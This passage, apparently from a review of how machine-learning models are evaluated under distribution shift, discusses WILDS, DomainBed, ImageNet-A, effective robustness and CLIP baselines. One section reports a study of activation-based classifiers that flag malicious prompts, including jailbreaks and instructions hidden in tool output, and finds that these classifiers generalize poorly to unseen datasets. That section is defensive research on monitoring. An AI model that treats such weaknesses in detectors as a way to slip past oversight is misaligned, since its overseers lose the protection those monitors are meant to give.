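| Name the animal (iWildCam) | Camera | Average F1 over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find ears of wheat (GlobalWheat) | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Name the land use from a satellite image (FMoW) | Year | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

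In Camelyon17, a network classifies small patches of lymph node tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and the test hospital supplies none of the training data. Koh and colleagues used equal numbers of patches with and without tumours, so different rates of cancer can't explain the 23-point drop in accuracy at the test hospital. Earlier studies of similar data suggest that staining is the main difference between hospitals, but patients and scanners may also differ. Accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs, so a tester who trained only one network could get a quite misleading figure.

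The iWildCam photographs come from 323 automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Lighting, vegetation, viewing angle and the mix of animals differ from camera to camera. The score is an average over 182 species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

These drops are weak evidence of how harmful a typical shift is, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out of the benchmark other realistic shifts that they tested and found did little harm, such as moving an object recogniser for self-driving cars to new locations.

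### Comparing with a model trained on the target

Performance may drop from P to P′ only because the task is harder under P′. For example, the wheat training data consists of European images, while the test images include fields in North America. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the ears harder for any model to separate.

Let A(P→P′) be the accuracy of a model trained on P and tested on P′. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

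A(P→P) − A(P→P′) = [A(P→P) − A(P′→P′)] + [A(P′→P′) − A(P→P′)]

The first bracket measures how much the two distributions differ in difficulty when each has a model trained for it. The second compares a model trained on the target distribution with one trained elsewhere, using the same test data. Koh and colleagues argue that only the second bracket measures the harm done by the shift.

Measuring it properly would take as many labelled training examples from P′ as from P, which testers rarely have. Koh and colleagues therefore replace some of the original training examples with examples from P′, keep the total about the same, and test on the remaining examples from P′. The comparison scores for wheat and land use come from models trained this way. On wheat, the model trained partly on P′ scored 63.3% and the model trained only on P scored 49.6%, so the difficulty of the images can't explain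 the 13.7-point gap. The estimate may be slightly low, because the mixed model has to fit both distributions.

The original land-use model was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. It was wrong on 67.7% of the test images in its worst region, but the model trained partly on recent images was still wrong on 51.4%. About three quarters of the errors would therefore have occurred without the shift, so the full error rate greatly overstates the failure to generalize over time.

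The comparison scores for animals and tumours, A(P→P), come from new examples in the training domains. This is reasonable for the animals, because Koh and colleagues divided a large number of cameras between training and testing at random, so the two groups should be about equally difficult. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so its groups may not be equally difficult, and some of its 23-point gap could come from test slides that are harder to read.

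### Leaving out one source at a time

A tester with data from several sources can treat each of them in turn as the new one:

1. Gather K datasets for the same task and make their labels agree.
2. Set one dataset aside, and train on the other K − 1.
3. Score the predictor on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put it back, remove the next one, and train again from the beginning, until each dataset has been left out once.
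5. Report the score for each dataset as well as the average, and compare them with the scores from ordinary cross-validation.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the examples together, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, five times over. Every source then appears in both the training and the test data, so recognising a source can help the predictor.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) made this comparison for classifiers that flag malicious prompts, such as attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. He merged two closely related datasets, then left out one dataset at a time.

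The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The classifier therefore put about 1 pair in 250 in the wrong order in the first test and about 1 in 11 in the second. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

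Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier could therefore often label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset, without detecting an attack. A second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop.

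The drop varied considerably between datasets. On one, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the classifier had not trained on any of that dataset, and on another it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. (Fomin calculated the two figures for each dataset on different samples of it.) Results also depended on the language model. On a dataset of attacks that hide instructions in the output of software tools, the classifier using Llama caught 98.9% of them, and the one using the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

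The fall in AUC may partly come from how the results were combined. The scores on the left-out datasets come from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a 0.7 from one may mean the same as a 0.5 from another. Comparing scores across classifiers can therefore put some pairs of prompts in the wrong order, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The five classifiers in cross-validation train on very similar data, so they have less of this problem. Fomin does report that the best threshold varied widely across the left-out datasets. That variation is still a problem for a company that has to fix one threshold in advance.

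The fall may have a cause other than shortcuts. Fomin identified 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Performance could also fall because the left-out dataset contains a kind of attack that the others lack. But if several datasets were built the same way, leaving out only one of them makes the test too easy.

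### Training on one source and testing on the others

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, reversed the procedure by training on a single dataset and testing on each of the others. Their predictors were multimodal reward models, which take a picture, a question and an answer, and score the answer as a person might. Developers use such scores to train language models. Each test example has two answers, and the predictor is right if it scores the better one higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

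Each model trained on one of three datasets of human or automated preferences (VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V). The models averaged 91.4% on new examples from the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues trained and tested the same models without the pictures.

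| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pictures | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Text alone | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Many of the examples concern what is in the picture, yet removing the picture hardly lowered the scores. POVID's worse answers are good answers with false details added, and Li and colleagues suggest that the added wording makes them recognizable. The text-only models still did well after the researchers balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers, so length was not the main clue.

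The models trained with pictures seem to have relied on similar clues. On unfamiliar datasets, they were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of that difference would appear anyway, because some pairs of answers are harder for any model.

Testing every combination of datasets also removes the effect of differences in difficulty on the average. Each dataset is used for training as often as for testing, so the first bracket in the formula above averages to zero. The 23-point gap is therefore also the average advantage of a model trained on the target dataset.

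POVID exposes a weakness in that comparison, however. A model trained on the target can learn shortcuts specific to it, and these probably explain much of that model's perfect score on POVID. A model trained elsewhere may score lower only because it hasn't learned how POVID's bad answers were written, even if it judges pictures just as well. The comparison still separates the target's difficulty from the effect of the shift, but that effect can include the loss of shortcuts that nobody wanted the model to use.

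### Choosing a model without the test data

Developers normally try several settings for training a network and keep the one with the best score on validation data. If they choose the setting by its score on P′ in a shifted evaluation, the test data have helped to produce the predictor, and P′ is no longer new to it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a researcher with unlimited access to the test domain could simply train on it.

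They found that many papers on domain generalization (training methods meant to work on unseen sources) didn't say how they had chosen their settings. To compare the methods fairly, they built a testbed called DomainBed, with seven image collections, ordinary training and eight specialised methods. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test source, and repeated everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They then chose among the settings in three ways:

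- By accuracy on validation images from the training sources.
- By leaving out one training source at a time. If D is the test source, they hold out A, B and C in turn, keep the settings with the best average, and retrain on all three.
- By accuracy on validation images from the test source, which they call oracle selection and do not accept as a valid benchmark.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
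|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training source | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Validation images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. On single collections, how they were chosen could matter far more. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every source. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label changes between sources, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when settings were chosen on the test source. When settings were chosen on the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. A paper that used the test source would have reported an advantage of nearly 12 points that nobody could obtain on an unseen source.

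Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They used a larger network than most earlier work and tuned more carefully, and they acknowledge that the older methods might improve with the same changes. Some of the apparent progress from specialised methods may have come from weak baselines.

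Later comparisons, including the one by Ye and colleagues, broadly agree. Koh and colleagues tried three methods on WILDS and saw a clear gain on only one of the ten datasets, which concerns toxic comments about minority groups. They chose their settings on a separate shifted validation set. For the animal photographs, this set came from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data, which gives developers some information about how a model performs on photographs from new cameras without tuning it on the test data.

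Test data can also influence the result less directly, when researchers choose the range of settings to search with the test scores in mind. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who note this problem in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommend testing each trained model on several sources, since settings that suit one by luck are less likely to suit them all. In one of their experiments, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 0.49 points when each test source had its own settings, and by 0.10 points when three sources shared the same settings.

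Yu and colleagues also question the custom of starting with a network already trained on ImageNet. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles, such a network scored 67.9% when only its last layer was retrained and 65.5% when all of it was. On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, and retraining the whole network gave 77.1%. They conclude that the ImageNet training had already supplied much of what the network needed for the photograph-like tests. The comparison doesn't prove this, because full retraining can also damage useful features, but it is a reason to check what data a network was trained on before its official training data.

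### Test images selected by a model's errors

A tester can also build P′ from examples that a model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues made ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sources. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted the photograph if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear, and picked clear photographs by hand.

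Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those. The whole collection has 7,500 unaltered photographs, and they estimate that people get about 90% right.

ImageNet-A was built from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so only other networks' scores on it are informative. If two classifiers were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the second would still be right on 80% of the photographs that the first got wrong. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select the photographs, was right on only about 2% of ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on ImageNet's own photographs of these classes. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 must therefore share many weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed several, such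 as a tendency to predict "hummingbird" whenever a photograph contains a hummingbird feeder.

The filter had already removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, and DenseNet-121 would probably have recognised most of those. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how the network would do on new, unfiltered photographs from the same websites.

The choice of ResNet-50 also shaped the results for later models. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% with 200 classes). Among the most accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, whose images were chosen without regard to any model's errors, each additional point on ImageNet came with only about 1.1 more points.

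The way its images were selected largely explains why ImageNet-A looks almost impossible for models below the bend and why progress looks remarkably fast above it. If a stronger network had filtered the images, the bend would presumably have appeared at a higher accuracy.

Taori and colleagues point to the same pattern in SWAG, a language test of everyday reasoning whose questions were also filtered using models. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%.

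## Comparing models across two test sets

A shifted evaluation usually gives the tester two scores per model, one under P and one under P′. Taori and colleagues use an invented pair of models to show how easily these scores can mislead. The first model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%.

The second model is one point more accurate under P′, but the first has a much smaller drop, losing 5 points while the second loses 14. The second is the better choice for use under P′. Neither measure is a reliable guide to which training method protects against the shift, because accuracy under P affects both. Models that are more accurate under P are usually more accurate under P′ too, however they were trained. The drop also tends to change with accuracy under P, as it did on ImageNetV2, where the more accurate models lost less.

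Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model's shifted accuracy with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy under P, acc₂ is accuracy under P′, and β(x) is the accuracy under P′ of a typical model whose accuracy under P is x.

### Fitting the baseline

To estimate β for ImageNet, Taori and colleagues took 78 "standard" models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any robustness method. They plotted each model's accuracy on one test set against its accuracy on the other and fitted a line.

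A straight line through ordinary percentages can make impossible predictions. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2, new = 1.11 × old − 20.2, gives a model with 10% accuracy a new score of −9%. Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy to its logit,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is as large a step as going from 90% to 93.1%. The baseline is then

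logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

and the tester converts the result back into a percentage.

The published scores of AlexNet (56.5% and 44.0%) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%) give a rough version of this line, with w ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48. For the first invented model, logit(0.80) is 1.39, so the line gives 0.91 × 1.39 − 0.48 ≈ 0.78, which converts back to 68.6%. The model scores 75%, so ρ is 6.4 points.

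| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected by the rough line | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% | +0.5 |
| First invented model | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 |
| Second invented model | 90% | 76% | 82.0% | −6.0 |

AlexNet and PNASNet both have a ρ of zero because the line was fitted to them, but PNASNet would appear more robust if we compared only their drops in accuracy. VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were not used to fit the line, yet both fall within about half a point of it.

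### Relative robustness

A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. If PNASNet replaced a quarter of its answers with random picks from the 1,000 classes, its ordinary accuracy would fall to 62.2% and its shifted accuracy to 54.2%. The rough line predicts a shifted accuracy of 49.3% at that ordinary accuracy, so the damaged PNASNet would have a ρ of about 5 points.

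To catch this, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the version of model f with some robustness method applied,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For the damaged PNASNet, τ is 54.2 − 72.2 = −18 points. Relative robustness alone isn't enough either, because changes that make a model more accurate in general usually raise it. A useful method that specifically helps with the shift should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

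### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They trained the models on P and tested them on P and P′. They then rescaled the accuracies with the probit, a function similar to the logit, and fitted a line to the results. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy on P′ that the line accounts for.

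| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the replication by Recht and colleagues | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
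| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Animal photographs (iWildCam), models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the ordinary accuracy of any conventionally trained model predicts its accuracy on the shifted data to within 1 percentage point. If so, a developer who expects a shift of this kind can choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy.

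Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, a tumour detection test, models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test set scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues warned about. Miller and colleagues suspect that similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital partly causes the spread by making the test set effectively smaller. When they imitated this similarity with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, scores on the shifted data did become more variable.

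The linear fit was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise (R² = 0.44) and for a version of the iWildCam data with a different split between training and test images. Even where a line fits the results on a whole test set, the trend can reverse within a subset.

Accuracy can be a poor way to compare models when some classes are much more common than others. A classifier that always predicts the most common class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the examples in each test set, regardless of the inputs. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for such lines in models trained on text embeddings, therefore also plots the F1 score averaged over classes, as the iWildCam test does.

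### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is y × μ plus random noise of size σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift shrinks or stretches μ by a factor α, moves it by a distance c in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. Working out the new accuracy gives

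Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + c(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues used 100,000 dimensions in a simulation, which makes θ·Δ about 0.003, so every classifier falls very close to one line.

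The drop in accuracy can still be large. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%. How well the line fits depends on whether the shift affects all the classifiers in the same way, while the size of the drop depends on how far the line lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. On ImageNetV2, the line fits almost perfectly, although models typically lose more than 10 percentage points.

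Older theory mostly bounded the drop in accuracy. A typical result is that |acc₁ − acc₂| cannot exceed some distance between P and P′, such as the total variation distance. For the cows and camels with reversed backgrounds, that distance is 0.8, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on P could score anything from 10% to 100% on P′. The bound is correct, but it can't explain why the accuracies of thousands of different models fall close to a line when it allows such a wide range.

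The mathematical model also suggests when a line should fail. The derivation assumes that the noise changes in size but not in shape. Gaussian noise breaks this assumption because it adds the same amount of variation to every pixel independently, while the variation in real photographs follows broad patterns. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The derivation also assumes that the direction of the shift, Δ, is unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who picks Δ after seeing the models can break the linear relationship, and a model pretrained on data that contain information about Δ can perform better than the line predicts.

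Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming Gaussian data. They assume instead that models agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If two models with accuracies of 80% and 90% made mistakes independently, both would be right on 72% of images. That figure would rise to 80% if the stronger model were right wherever the weaker one is. Mania and Sra prove that, under their assumption, a linear trend must appear unless the shift is large. Earlier evidence supports the assumption. For example, DenseNet-121 shares many errors with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

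Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on either. These models lay closer to the diagonal than models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still scored lower on the new images. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

### From transformed images to new ones

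Transforming images takes much less work than collecting new ones, so it would be useful if good scores on transformed images predicted good scores on new ones. Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. Of these models, 86 used a robustness method, 30 were trained on much more data, and the rest were standard models. The conditions covered seven natural shifts, 38 versions of image corruptions (most of them at five severities), images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial attacks.

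They calculated each non-standard model's effective robustness under every shift, then measured the correlation between the values for synthetic shifts and those for natural ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a synthetic test predicts the natural one perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

| Natural shift | Correlation with image corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
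|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of several video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of several video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that there is "often little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts, which is a fair description of the first three rows. A ResNet-50 trained with two methods of altering images, DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 58% on the corrupted images, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary model. The gain of 17 points on the corrupted images therefore came with a gain of less than 1 point in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

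Using ImageNetV2 as the main example makes transfer harder to detect. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from harder images, which leaves little for a robustness method to correct. Most models have an effective robustness within one percentage point of zero, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error could hide much of any relationship.

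Robustness to some individual corruptions correlated more strongly than the average did. Effective robustness to changed brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and up to 0.48 on ObjectNet. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with changed brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2. The correlation may exist only because some third property of a model helps with both.

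The main exception was more training data. Among accurate models, the largest values of ρ on ImageNetV2 came from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes (2.1 points), several models trained on a billion Instagram images (1.5) and EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra Google images (1.1). These gains are small. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same Google collection had a ρ of −0.2, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gains.

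To examine the quantity of training data separately, Taori and colleagues trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not. They suggest that diversity is what matters. The evidence is indirect, because all the subsets were smaller than ImageNet and more data might help only in much larger collections.

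In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found the same gap between synthetic and natural shifts while trying to estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labelling them. They measured several distances between the ordinary and the shifted images, used corrupted images to learn how accuracy falls with distance, and applied the result to natural shifts. The predictions were worse than using the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy.

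The change in a model's average confidence worked much better. If a model is 76% accurate under P, and its average confidence falls from 80% under P to 65% under P′, the simplest version of this method predicts an accuracy of 76 − 15 = 61% under P′. With a correction learned from corrupted images, the method cut the prediction error on natural shifts by nearly half. So synthetic shifts can help to calibrate predictions about natural ones, if the measure behaves similarly under both.

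### Video frames

The highest correlations in the table come from video. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may name the object correctly in one and not in the next. Taori and colleagues used the accuracy on one chosen frame per video as acc₁. For acc₂, they counted a model as correct only if it was right on every one of up to 20 similar nearby frames. This tests each model on its own worst frame, as in an adversarial attack, although the frames are unaltered.

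Models trained to resist adversarial attacks did well on effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Many of them are versions of ResNet-50, so they can be compared with the ordinary network to calculate relative robustness. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, these versions averaged an effective robustness (ρ) of 4.3 points and a relative robustness (τ) of −8.5.

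The two numbers are compatible because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. If the original ResNet-50 was on the line, the lower single-frame accuracy of its adversarially trained versions implied that they would do about 13 points worse than it on the hard frames. They did only 8.5 points worse. The adversarially trained models are more consistent from frame to frame than other models of their accuracy, but the ordinary ResNet-50 would still give a video system more right answers. On YTBB-Robust, the average loss was only 0.7 points. Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on both collections (2.4 and 7.4 points).

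### Evidence that transformations can help

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) set out to challenge an early version of Taori and colleagues' results. They built four new natural test collections and used them to compare the effects of larger models, extra training data, altered training images and self-attention (a component that relates distant parts of an image).

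ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong, while a version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix got 53.2% wrong. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the two networks had error rates of 7.9% and 8.0%, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Both methods create altered training images without using the test images. DeepAugment passes photographs through a neural network while randomly disturbing that network's internal workings, and AugMix combines simple edits.

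"The Many Faces of Robustness" compares models' errors on ImageNet-C's artificial blur with their errors on 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. The methods that reduced errors on artificial blur also reduced them on real blur, and ranked in nearly the same order. The size of the reduction was less consistent. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on artificial blur by about 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on real blur by only 7, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

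The other two collections gave different results. One contains Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts. A network trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27.2% on new shops from the same countries and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing the year or the camera hardly affected the error. The last collection contains photographs of clothes that vary in size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom, and no method did much better on it than its score on the ordinary test set would predict.

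Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that altering the training images helps when the natural shift changes texture or fine detail, as the alterations do, but does little when the new images show different buildings, or clothes from a different angle. They call their results on renditions and blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests, but their results on shop fronts and clothes support only the narrower conclusion.

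Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their tests and confirmed the gain. The ResNet-50 trained with both methods had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was only 0.35 across all non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. The two groups therefore disagree more about which natural shifts a general statement should cover than about the measurements.

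More data also helped less reliably than in the original tests. Pretraining on a collection with about ten times as many labelled images lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains a lot of artwork, so that network may have already seen renditions like those in ImageNet-R.

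Two later studies add some support for transfer. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and images they had generated to show shifts. It improved on real shifted images and lost little accuracy on ImageNet. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a network whose internal features rotate with the image when it turns by 90 degrees. The network beat its ordinary counterpart by 15.3 points when both moved from a collection of pet photographs to one of dog photographs, and by 2.3 points on tumour slides, which have no right way up, from other hospitals. These are gains in relative robustness, which could still come from higher ordinary accuracy.

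### The choice of reference models

Effective robustness depends on the models used to fit β as well as on the model under test. If most developers adopted a training method that helped with a shift, and testers then counted it as standard, the fitted line would rise. The method's effective robustness would then fall towards zero, even though no model had become less accurate.

A reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, doubted that a line on logit axes is the best way to control for ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A had needed two lines that meet at ResNet-50, and the reviewer asked what a tester should do if a future test set didn't fit a single line either. Another reviewer replied that a single line predicts well on the other test sets, and that a test set that didn't fit one would be interesting for that reason.

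The first reviewer also pointed out that relative robustness needs an original model f, and that there is no obvious choice when the robustness method is a new architecture. Others criticised the reliance on ImageNet, or would have preferred ObjectNet to ImageNetV2 as the main example. A published ρ is best read alongside its scatter plot, which Miller and colleagues recommend publishing.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) avoids reference models by defining "effective robustness" as the ratio acc₂/acc₁, the share of a model's accuracy that remains after the shift. Adding random guesses can't raise this ratio, since it shrinks both accuracies by nearly the same factor. But the ratio brings back the original problem of favoring models with higher ordinary accuracy. AlexNet keeps 78% of its accuracy on ImageNetV2, while PNASNet, which is more accurate to begin with, keeps 87%.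 The paper mostly compares models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, which both definitions rank in the same order, and recalculates the results with the original definition where the rankings might differ.

### Models trained on different data

Using the reference line assumes that every model in the comparison was trained on data from P. This assumption fails for models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without any ImageNet training, by checking whether the photograph fits the caption "a photo of a dog" better than "a photo of a cat". By the usual measure, CLIP models have far higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

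Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this advantage can depend on the choice of ordinary test. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models. When held-out YFCC images were used instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models. A model does relatively badly on an ordinary test drawn from another model's training distribution, so the baseline gives it a low predicted score under P′, and an average score there looks robust.

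Their repair is to use an ordinary test set for each training distribution and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

where x and y are the accuracies on the two ordinary tests. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted tests, in a comparison of ImageNet with LAION, a collection of captioned web images.

| Models | ρ with one ordinary test (points) | ρ with two ordinary tests (points) |
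|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The first two rows are fairly weak evidence because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to those models, and an extra variable that separates the two groups tends to bring both averages close to zero. The downloaded models are a better test because they were not used in the fit. Their average advantage almost disappears, although on ImageNet-R they keep 7.5 of their original 39.8 points.

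The same experiments show why a high R² can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, R² for CIFAR-10.2 was 0.981, but the line missed by 2.2 points on average. The ImageNet models were 3.9 points above it. When models range from very weak to very good, a line can explain nearly all the variation and still miss by more than the difference a researcher wants to measure.

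Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. That is right if the aim is to judge the training method apart from the data, but somebody choosing a model to recognise sketches may not care whether its accuracy comes from the method or the data. The plane also requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build if the developer keeps the data secret. Some models fit neither category, such as those made with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a CLIP model with those of a version trained further on ImageNet. These models kept an average ρ of 4.7 points even with two ordinary tests, but it is unclear what their training distribution is.

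*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) finds that pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as they are fine-tuned on a specific task. Testers comparing two pretrained models therefore have to check that both have had a similar amount of fine-tuning.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

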